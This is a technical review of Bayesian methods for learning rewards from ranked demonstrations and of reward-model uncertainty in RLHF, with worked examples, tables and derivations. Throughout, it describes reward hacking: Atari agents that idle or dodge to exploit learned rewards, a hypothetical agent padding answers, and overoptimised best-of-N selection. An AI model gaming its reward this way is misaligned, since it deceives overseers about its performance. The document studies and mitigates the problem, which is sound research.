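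Cutting the episodes to a fixed length is a useful check but a poor general solution, because it ignores survival, which is part of playing Space Invaders well. It also hides any failure after the cut-off and leaves out players who die before reaching it. The margins are also small, and the player who hides still has a slightly higher bound than the one who shoots the shelters, even though the latter scores 80.

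The Beam Rider recordings all lasted 1,000 steps. A good player had a bound of 5.8, and a poor one had 4.5. A player who moved and fired as much as possible while trying not to hit anything had a bound of 2.4. A player who sought out enemy bullets and never fired had the lowest bound, 0.8. This correct ranking is some of the best evidence for the method, because neither how long the players survived nor how active they looked can explain it.

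The four Enduro recordings each lasted 3,325 steps. The bounds were −113.2 for a good driver, −130.4 for one who alternately passed cars and let them pass, −160.6 for one who stayed beside the last car, and −214.3 for one who rammed other cars at high speed. This order is again sensible, but the last two drivers both had a true score of zero, so their true scores don't show which should rank lower.

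However, the good driver's bound of −113.2 is lower than the no-op policy's −31.7, even though the driver scored 177 and the episodes were equally long. The driver's mean return, 246.7, is also almost the same as the no-op policy's 245.9. If both sets of figures come from the same posterior, the bounds can rank people or agents among themselves but can't rank people against agents. This may be because a person's driving looks different on screen from that of the agents in the demonstrations. The test also had only one recording of each behaviour, all made by the same researcher.

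### A worse player with a higher bound

Equal episode lengths don't guarantee a correct ranking. Brown and colleagues also compared three Beam Rider agents over their first 2,000 steps: one trained on the true score, the MAP agent, and one trained on an earlier version of Bayesian REX. The third agent had found a new reward hack. It survived for a long time by alternating between left and right to keep its ship between two of the enemies' lines of fire.

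| Agent | Mean return | 0.05-VaR | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| MAP agent | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Reward hack | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

The bound correctly ranks the hack last, even though the researchers hadn't designed this hack as a test. But the MAP agent's bound is almost twice that of the agent trained on the true score, although the latter scored more than three times as many points.

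Selection is a likely explanation. Training pushed the MAP agent towards behaviour that its learned reward scores highly, including behaviour scored highly by mistake. If the other posterior samples share those mistakes because they use the same features and rankings, they will also score the agent too highly. Tien and colleagues saw the same effect with point estimates. A bound is therefore less trustworthy for a policy trained on the posterior than for one obtained another way.

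The 2,000-step limit may make the MAP agent look worse than it is. It scores about 5,900 over full games, probably in part because it survives to score later. But the bound and the 2,000-step score cover the same steps, and over those steps the bound ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

### Adding the hack to the ranking

Once someone has noticed a mistake, correcting it takes little work. For Breakout, Brown and colleagues added two recordings to the original 12: a game played by the MAP agent, ranked above all the others, and one played by the no-op policy, ranked below them. This increased the number of comparisons from 66 to 91. For Seaquest, they added only a 3,000-step recording of the no-op policy and ranked it last. They then ran the sampler again.

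| Game | Policy | True score | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | B | 15.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| | C | 27.7 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| | D | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| | MAP agent | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| | No-op | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Seaquest | A | 338.6 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| | B | 827.2 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| | C | 872.2 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| | D | 887.6 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| | No-op | 0 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

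The six Breakout policies are now in the right order, and the no-op policy in Seaquest has dropped from first to last. Each correction took minutes because it didn't require training a new feature network.

In Seaquest, D's mean return under the posterior fell by about 94%, from 55.8 to 3.2, when the samples could no longer reward survival for its own sake. The new ranking reflects skill less accurately, because it places D slightly below both B and C.

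The results show that Bayesian REX can incorporate a correction, but not that it learns to recognise hacks in general. The added recordings came from the same policies that were then evaluated, so the new rankings mostly reflect the information that had just been added. A harder test would add recordings of the no-op policy and then evaluate a different way of surviving without scoring, such as the left-and-right hack from Beam Rider.

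The original bounds would also have been more useful for finding the problem in Breakout than in Seaquest. The MAP agent's bound in Breakout was so low that the user would have had reason to look more closely. In Seaquest, the hacking policy had the best bound, so the user would have discovered the hack only by watching that policy before using it.

The Breakout figures also seem inconsistent with the paper's description of the prior, which requires the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative return. After the correction, that demonstration is a recording of the no-op policy, whose screen hardly changes. Any reward that gives the recording a non-negative return should also give the policy one, yet the policy's published mean return is −5.0. The researchers must have dropped the restriction in this run or applied it to a different demonstration. They don't mention the change, which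 someone repeating the experiment would need to know about.

### Bounds from ensembles and dropout

Brown and colleagues repeated the bound tests with their T-REX ensemble and their dropout network. Counting a no-op policy as exposed if its bound is lower than that of checkpoint A, their tables give these totals:

| | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint pairs in the right order | 29 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
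| No-op policies exposed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Dropout orders every pair of checkpoints correctly but gives very high bounds to three of the no-op policies. For example, the no-op policy's bound is 10,478.5 in Seaquest and 849.8 in Enduro, while D's bounds are 214.2 and 422.3. In Enduro, the no-op policy's race is shorter than D's, so a simple reward for survival can't explain its higher bound. Brown and colleagues also cite the theoretical objection that dropout's spread does not shrink towards zero as the data grow. The spread therefore doesn't necessarily measure the uncertainty from having too few demonstrations.

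The ensemble, by contrast, exposes all five no-op policies. Its mean return alone would have been enough to expose them, because the no-op policy has the lowest mean return in every game. Brown and colleagues mainly stress that the ensemble's bounds are uninformative about the other policies. In Breakout, the bounds rank the four checkpoints in exactly the reverse of their true order.

Some of the ensemble's success in exposing hacks is accidental. Its predictions are relative to checkpoint A. In Breakout, the no-op policy's predicted return falls by about 0.39 for every step it lasts beyond A's average episode. The mean and MAP agents, which score about 400 points, lose 0.40 and 0.37 per extra step, so the ensemble penalises long games whether or not the agent is playing. T-REX's equal-length snippets don't determine the value of an extra step, so the networks could just as easily have learned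 to reward longer games. The Beam Rider result is more convincing because the predicted return rises with skill from A to D and is lowest for the no-op policy.

The comparison of bounds is also unfair to the ensemble. Bayesian REX takes its percentile only over reward functions, whereas the ensemble's percentile seems to include variation between episodes. The researchers subtracted each network's average for A, which made all five averages zero. A percentile over the networks alone would therefore be zero for A, but the published bound for A in Beam Rider is −119.5. Returns tend to vary more in longer games, which lowers the percentile for better players. Ranking by the ensemble's mean return instead orders 22 of the 30 checkpoint pairs correctly.

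These tests therefore don't show that sampling the last layer exposes hacks better than an ensemble. The evidence for Bayesian REX is that its bounds do reasonably well on both tasks, whereas each alternative fails badly at one. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure uncertainty in the reward models used to train language models from human feedback. But *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes earlier findings that ensemble members can share failure modes. The samples in Seaquest have the same weakness, since almost all of them overrate the idle player.

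### Different features, different verdicts

No independent team seems to have published a replication of the Atari bounds. The closest to a second test is the 2019 workshop version by Brown and Niekum, which used the same games and kinds of checkpoints. It took its 65 features from networks trained only on the rankings, used a uniform prior, and estimated each policy's feature counts from 30 episodes. Comparing the two versions shows how much the results depend on such choices.

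In Breakout, the workshop version's bounds put all seven policies in the correct order, while the later version's bounds do less well. The workshop bounds are −1.7 for A, 3.6 for B, 7.5 for C and 11.6 for D. The mean and MAP agents, which score about 393 and 420, have bounds of 25.2 and 75.7. The no-op policy has a very high mean return of 6,256.2 but a bound of −134.9.

The two versions differ less on the no-op policy than they appear to. Under the same normal approximation as before, the ratio of the policy's mean to its standard deviation is 1.61 in the workshop version and 1.69 in the later one, so the relative uncertainty is similar in both posteriors. The bound changes sign at a ratio of 1.645, so a small change in the ratio can determine whether the test exposes the policy.

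In Beam Rider, the workshop version gives misleading bounds for the agents trained on its own rewards. D scores 2,618.5 and has a bound of 9.6. The mean agent scores only 878.7, and 44 in its worst game, but has a bound of 61.2. The MAP agent scores 1,842.6 and has a bound of 46.5. Both last more than twice as long as D. In Enduro, the best policy tested scores 569.7 and has the highest mean return but the lowest bound, −176.5.

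Brown and Niekum acknowledge that the posterior is less useful for ranking policies in some games, and they suspect the features had overfitted to the rankings. The later version added the self-supervised training tasks, and its Enduro bounds are much better, with all seven policies in the right order. But the researchers also changed the prior and the normalisation of the weights, so the improvement may not come from the features.

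Both papers report one set of features and one posterior per game. Training the feature network from several random starting points, and sampling a new posterior for each, would show whether the no-op policy's rank in Breakout or Seaquest changes from run to run.

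## Using the posterior to choose policies and questions

Besides scoring a finished policy with posterior samples, a user can train a new policy to do reasonably well under many sampled rewards at once, or use disagreements between samples to decide what to ask the demonstrator next.

### Training against the worst plausible rewards

Training a policy to have the highest possible 0.05-VaR is impractical. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) instead. Let X be a policy's expected return under a reward drawn from the posterior. CVaR is the average of X over the worst 1 − α of the posterior, and for a finite set of samples it equals

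CVaR_α(X) = max over c of { c − E[max(0, c − X)] / (1 − α) },

where the best c is the Value at Risk itself. In the toy game with four candidate rewards, the idle policy has a return of −12 under a candidate with a posterior probability of 5.3%, and its next-lowest return is 0. Its 10th percentile is therefore 0, but its CVaR over the worst 10% is −6.3.

Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

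λE[X] + (1 − λ)CVaR_α(X),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the result is the best policy for the mean reward, and with λ = 0 only the tail counts. Over the worst 5% of the toy posterior, the policy that plays has a CVaR of 0.8 and the idle policy has one of −12, while their means are 4.4 and 11.8. BROIL therefore prefers the idle policy if λ is above about 0.63.

In small tasks, BROIL can find the best policy exactly. It searches over u(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The expected return under any sampled reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and CVaR can be expressed with linear constraints, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem. A laptop took 119 seconds to solve a gridworld with 3,600 states, not counting the time to sample the posterior. The method needs the transition probabilities and a finite list of states.

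BROIL can also optimise the policy's margin over the demonstrator, w · (Φ_π − Φ_E), where Φ_E is the average feature sum of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret, although a higher value is better. In the toy game, the playing policy beats the average demonstration by at least 0.67 under all four candidates. The idle policy falls short of it by 11.6 under the candidate that penalises survival.

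The two forms can recommend different behaviour. In one gridworld, a single demonstration reaches the exit over white squares, but from some other squares the shortest way out crosses red ones. How bad red squares are remains uncertain under the posterior. The best policy for the mean reward takes the shortcut. With λ = 0, the form based on return still crosses one red square, because white squares may also carry a penalty and a detour crosses more of them. The form based on the margin avoids red completely, because the demonstrator never touched red, so a reward that heavily penalises it would lower the return of a robot that crosses it but not the demonstrator's.

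In this gridworld, BROIL had a better mean and CVaR than two older methods, one that ignores risk and one that assumes the worst possible reward. This was almost guaranteed, because BROIL optimises both measures under the same 2,000 samples used for the test. The experiment had no true reward to check against.

### Training without a model of the environment

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extend the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

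1. Run the current policy and record the episodes.
2. Compute its average return under every sampled reward, using the same episodes.
3. Find the sampled rewards that make up the worst 1 − α of the posterior.
4. Adjust the policy towards actions that did well, giving each sampled reward in that tail a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) and every other sample a weight of λ.

With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a reward in the tail counts six times as much as one outside it. As the policy improves under the rewards in the tail, others may replace them. The extra samples require more computation but no more time in the environment.

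Javed and colleagues tested the algorithm on posteriors from Bayesian REX. In TrashBot, a simulated robot should collect trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. In Reacher, a robot arm should touch a target, and the demonstrations never show it entering a certain region. The point estimate in the table is the single most likely reward.

| | Point estimate | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
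|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: trash collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey area | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Reacher: steps in the unknown region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The benefit of caution is clearest in Reacher. The demonstrations contain no information about the unknown region, so its sampled reward weights range from −1 to 1. Their mean happened to be positive, and the agent trained on the mean reward often entered the region. PG-BROIL avoided the region and spent about as much time at the target as that agent did.

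In TrashBot, three comparisons between recordings left it unclear whether people wanted the robot to collect trash or just to stay in the white area, much like the confusion between good play and survival in Atari. The mean reward weighted the two about equally. Many of the posterior samples penalised time in the white area, so a cautious policy couldn't rely on staying there. But risk aversion may not explain the whole improvement. If the robot earns the white-area reward even while it collects trash, the best policy for the mean reward would collect trash too, and the low score of the agent trained on that reward would partly be a failure of training.

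In Atari Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7. PG-BROIL learned to avoid punches as well as land them. This test used three hand-written features. Javed and colleagues leave learning from raw pixels to future work.

They report results for the best λ they tried in TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3). A user without the true score could not identify these values. Setting λ as low as possible isn't a safe default either. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, because training on the tail alone was unstable.

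### How much caution to choose

The published Atari bounds give a rough idea of how λ would work with 64 learned features. If returns are normally distributed over the samples, the CVaR over the worst 5% is about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. Applying the BROIL objective to the policies Brown and colleagues tested on Atari gives these choices. The calculation is not from any of the papers.

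| Game | λ | Policy chosen | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Below 0.98 | Checkpoint D | 2,587 |
| | Above 0.98 | No-op | 0 |
| Breakout | Below 0.33 | Checkpoint C or D | 28 or 41 |
| | 0.33 to 0.89 | No-op | 0 |
| | Above 0.89 | MAP agent | 401 |
| Seaquest | Any | No-op | 0 |

A λ between 0.89 and 0.98 selects the best policy in both Beam Rider and Breakout, but this range can't be found without the true scores. It also depends on the no-op policy running for only 7,000 steps in Breakout. If the no-op policy ran for 99,994 steps, it would rank above the MAP agent at every λ.

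In Breakout, too much caution would also lead a user to reject the best player, the MAP agent. This would happen if the user gave the tail more than about a tenth of the weight. Brown and colleagues warn about too much caution as well, using the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They also say that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

In Seaquest, caution makes no difference, because even the worst 5% of the posterior consists mostly of rewards that favour idling.

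### Asking where the policy might be wrong

A robot that can ask questions may be able to reduce its uncertainty instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the policy-loss bound to choose questions. The robot finds the best policy for the MAP reward, then computes that policy's loss from each possible starting state under every sampled reward. It asks for the right action in the state where the 95th percentile of the loss is highest. After each answer, it samples rewards from the new posterior, and it stops when the highest of these 95th percentiles falls below a threshold ε. The robot can also act from the chosen state and ask the person which parts of its behaviour were good.

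The rule is quick to compute. In gridworlds with 64 squares and 48 features, choosing a question of the second kind took 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for an older method that estimates how much each question would reveal about the reward. The older method learned more from each answer. The rule's advantage over random questions depends on the task. It was small in these gridworlds, where almost any state was informative. In a gridworld where few states were informative, random questions took 3.45 times more demonstrations than the rule to bring the worst loss below 0.01. The user can decide when to stop by checking the bound on policy loss, but the method doesn't guarantee how many questions that will take.

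A robot could use a simpler stopping rule, such as stopping when its policy has not changed for several demonstrations, or when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations it has set aside. Trinh and colleagues compared both rules with their bound on normalised loss. The first rule was much less accurate about whether the policy was good enough, because a policy also stays the same when new demonstrations repeat what earlier ones showed. The second was about as accurate as the bound, but in the gridworld and driving tasks the bound needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations.

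When the robot chose the states by the risk-aware rule, the number it needed to see fell by a further 13%. The 11 people in Trinh and colleagues' user study seem to have chosen even better. At the same threshold, the robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from them than from a simulated teacher that picked states at random. The researchers suspect that people naturally pick informative examples.

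Checking the bound after every demonstration also gives the robot many chances to stop too early. This does no harm on average if the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right, but it can raise the error rate above 5% for a particular true reward.

### How much a further demonstration can reveal

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness of the risk-aware rule. A large loss from one state may come from a mistake the robot would make much later, in which case asking about the first state reveals little. The paper also shows that a method can get stuck if it asks wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict. The method asked forever about a "jail" square with no way out and learned nothing, because all actions there are equally good, which makes the expert's choice unpredictable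 but uninformative.

Their own rule aims for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning its loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For each state and alternative action, they label the robot's choice as correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. The robot then requests a demonstration from the starting state that it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about these labels.

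Their main theorem says that as long as no policy meets the PAC standard, there is a state where one more expert action provides, on average, information of at least

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If the standard isn't met, there must be some state where the robot's action may be a serious mistake but may also be right. The expert would behave differently in those two cases, so watching the expert there helps to tell them apart. The total uncertainty about the labels is finite, and dividing it by this minimum gives an upper limit on the expected number of questions. If β is zero, the expert acts at random, the minimum is zero and the limit is infinite.

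Bajgar and colleagues say this is the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. However, the limit is far too high to use for planning. It is about 1.5 trillion questions for a gridworld with 100 squares, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. In their experiment on gridworlds of that size, the robot met the standard within 50 questions.

The version that performed better also weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The theorem applies to the unweighted version, which Bajgar and colleagues report performed about as well as the risk-aware rule. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the better result.

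### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh addressed ambiguous rewards by observing the same expert in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next, from a fixed set of environments with the same reward but different dynamics. A demonstration is informative about a direction in weight space if changing the reward weights in that direction would noticeably change the expert's behaviour in that environment. After a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the learner picks the one most informative about the directions it knows least about.

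The method keeps one estimate of the reward with a confidence region around it, not a Bayesian posterior, so its guarantee does not depend on a prior. After the warm-up, with high probability, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. A new environment may have further error from directions that none of the available environments reveals, and no number of questions can remove this error.

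In a test with 100 random mazes, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose as with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. This was without the warm-up that the guarantee requires. With a warm-up of one third of the budget, it caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes where it was impossible to reach any goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all reachable squares are equally good.

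All of these experiments used small environments with known features or, in the continuous tasks, states described by a few numbers. Villin and colleagues suggest extending their method to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features, which is close to what Bayesian REX does.

### Showing the idle game

Bayesian REX learns from comparisons, so a natural question to ask is which of two recordings is better. In the toy game, a user could ask someone to compare the idle game, which has feature sums (0, 20), to the worst demonstration, (1, 2). The four candidates predict very different answers, so the response would provide about 0.58 bits of information on average, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. Comparing a typical game by the playing policy, (4, 4), to the best demonstration, (3, 5), would provide only 0.11 bits.

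If the person ranks the idle game below the worst demonstration, multiplying each candidate's likelihood by the probability of that answer gives a new posterior.

| Weights (hits, survival) | Posterior before | Probability of the answer | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.37 | 0.000001 | 0.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.00000002 | 0.00 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

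The idle policy's mean return falls from 11.8 to −2.7, while the playing policy's falls only from 4.4 to 3.3. The idle policy's CVaR over the worst 5% stays at −12, and the playing policy's stays at 0.8. BROIL now selects the playing policy at every λ, so the user no longer has to decide how cautious to be.

But the answer also made the candidate that penalises survival about four times as probable. The mean reward now subtracts 0.13 for every minute survived and adds 0.96 for every hit, so an agent that hits fewer than one enemy every seven minutes would earn more reward by ending the game. The Seaquest repair had a similar drawback.

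The comparison requires a recording of the idle game. In a gridworld, the robot can go through a complete list of states, but nobody can list every way of playing an Atari game. One option is to record agents trained on the learned reward and ask about their behaviour. This would have missed the hack in Seaquest, because the trained agent never found it. Tien and colleagues asked questions of this kind repeatedly, and that did not solve the problem either.

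Even with the recording available, a rule that selects comparisons on which the sampled rewards disagree might not choose it. In Beam Rider, the samples are split almost evenly over whether the no-op policy is better than ordinary play, so a comparison would provide nearly 1 bit. In Seaquest, about 99% of them favour the no-op policy, so the same comparison would provide less than 0.1 bits on average. The rule would treat the answer as known, although a person watching the recording would prefer ordinary play.

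## Posterior uncertainty in language-model reward models

Developers of language models also learn rewards from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure, RLHF, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so an episode has only one step.

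The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a feature vector z, and the reward is

r = θ · z,

where θ is a vector of weights. With the features frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Bayesian REX uses the same linear form, so a posterior over θ is again cheap to compute. There are many more weights, since Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, compared with 64 for the Atari network. But there are also far more data, because public preference datasets contain tens of thousands of comparisons instead of 66.

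### A mean and a variance for each answer

The Laplace approximation avoids MCMC by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian. The Gaussian's centre is the posterior's peak, and its width comes from the curvature there. *RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty methods, describes the calculation:

1. Give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.
2. Find the most probable weights, θ_MAP.
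3. Compute the curvature matrix H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ. The sum runs over the comparisons, d is the difference between the two answers' features, and p is the model's probability for the observed preference.
4. For a new answer with features z, report a mean reward of θ_MAP · z and a variance of zᵀH⁻¹z.

A comparison reduces uncertainty only along the direction in feature space in which its two answers differ. The reduction is largest when the model gives each answer a probability near one half of being preferred. With 4,096 features, computing the variance of a reward takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than running the language model requires.

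A hypothetical reward model has two features, length in hundreds of words and number of sources cited. In each of 100 comparisons, one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and people prefer the longer one 73 times. With λ = 1, the weight on length has a posterior mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Because no answer cites a source, the weight on sources keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

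The posterior correctly assigns high uncertainty to the value of citing sources. But it assigns fairly high probability to longer answers being better, although people may have preferred them because they contained more information. An agent that pads its answers would exploit a feature whose value has little posterior uncertainty.

### The cautious reward

In RLHF, the language model usually maximises

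E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference model, typically the language model before this stage of training. Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It is not the β that described the reliability of preferences in earlier sections.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a single number to use in place of r when an answer's reward has a distribution p. The derivation imagines an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays a cost that grows with the change:

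r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The solution takes four steps:

1. The adversary's best choice is Q(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. This moves probability towards low rewards.
2. For this Q, log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C, so the cost β KL(Q ‖ p) equals −E_Q[r] − β log C.
3. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term, which leaves r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].
4. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and so

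r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

Three older rules for combining an ensemble of reward models follow from the general formula. A very large β gives the ensemble's mean, and a β close to zero gives its lowest score. The Gaussian case gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, a rule that users previously had to tune by hand.

The Gaussian formula can be far too pessimistic when the scores are not Gaussian. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. With β = 0.25, the general formula gives −1.6, while the Gaussian formula gives −4.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also inaccurate, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

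The size of the penalty also depends on an arbitrary choice. The derivation uses the same β for the adversary and the reference model, which the paper says is only for simplicity. With β = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the reward by 2.

Subtracting the variance term is a choice to avoid risk, like choosing a low λ in BROIL, and Bayes' rule does not require it. The objective is linear in r, so averaging it over the posterior replaces r with its mean, in line with Ramachandran and Amir's result for the mean reward. The paper also gives a different Bayesian derivation, which treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal, and there the variance term is added.

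In the invented example, an answer without sources that is L hundred words long has a cautious reward of about 0.95L − 0.024L²/β. This reward rises with length up to about 2,000 words if β = 1, and up to about 200 words if β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits padding, but the limit doesn't depend on how long people want answers to be. Ten times as many comparisons of the same kind would raise the limit about tenfold.

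### Testing the uncertainty on pairs of answers

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* contains no experiments, and its formula is only as good as the variance it receives. The *RewardUQ* team compared four ways of estimating that uncertainty:

| Method | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of the same frozen features |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments to the language model's layers |
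| Dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer |
| Bayesian linear head | The Laplace approximation |

The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward of an answer is implicit in how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference model.

The two ensembles needed a correction because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to every reward. Each member's rewards can shift by a different constant, and they then appear to conflict even if all the members rank the answers identically. The correction was a penalty that keeps the rewards centred near zero.

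Each method was tuned on about 62,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. Other training runs used two datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the adapter and dropout methods were used only on models of up to 4 billion. Some models were general-purpose, and others had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preferences.

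The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that use frozen features improved greatly when the features came from an existing reward model. With features from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the whole network.

The main score counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap. It adds credit for confident correct predictions and subtracts a penalty for confident mistakes:

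score = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W),

where W is the share of correct predictions, and CT and CF are the shares that are confident and correct, or confident and wrong. This score can favour a model that reports no uncertainty at all. Suppose two models are both right on 80 of 100 pairs. The first is confident about 40 of its correct predictions and 5 of its mistakes, so 89% of its confident predictions are right, and it scores 0.34. The second is confident about everything and scores 0.40.

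The calibration tests are more direct. In the two models the team examined in detail, the predicted preference probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the bounds was below 0.01. But the bound error is above zero only when an observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would also score well. It is also averaged over groups of predictions, which can hide individual failures.

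The intervals for the Bayesian head are narrower than standard credible intervals for two reasons. To reduce the computation in each update, the team left out the factor p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. This at least halves the standard deviation in directions that the data determine well. The intervals also extend only half of this reduced standard deviation to each side. Their good calibration on these datasets is an empirical result, and it may not hold for answers from a model trained to maximise the reward.

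### Picking one answer from many

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to optimise a reward without further training. The language model writes N answers, and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N grows, the reward model is increasingly likely to have overrated the chosen answer.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty for unfamiliar answers. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and its squared error on a new answer is the penalty. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the true reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning), but the second network trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives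 the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so the benefit there came from choosing typical answers rather than from using an uncertain reward more carefully. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the answer looked unfamiliar because it ignored the required format.

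This penalty also behaves differently from a posterior variance. The networks that reproduced the features most accurately led to worse selections, apparently because they could reproduce the features of unusual answers too. The results support caution about unfamiliar answers, but they don't test the Laplace approximation.

### Penalties during training

Training gives a policy more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on summarising online posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). A separate "gold" model supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later judged the results, so the researchers could measure reward hacking without human raters.

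The table shows the percentage of each policy's answers that the gold model rated above the reference answers. Pythia and Qwen are families of language models, and the number after each name is the model's parameter count in billions.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1 | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5 | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8 | TL;DR, Qwen 3 | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the reward | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
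| No uncertainty penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Last-layer uncertainty (AdvPO) | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble penalty applies the mean-minus-variance rule to three reward models. It did worse than no penalty in all four summarisation tests. It did better in both AlpacaFarm tests, but only by leaving the policy about as good as it was before training. Each model in the ensemble was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable. With the smallest policy, larger ensemble models didn't help either.

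AdvPO is closer to the Laplace approach. It builds a region of plausible rewards from the last-layer features of the reward model's training data, then optimises the policy against a pessimistic reward in that region. It beat training without a penalty in five of the six tests, though by only 0.1 points in one of them.

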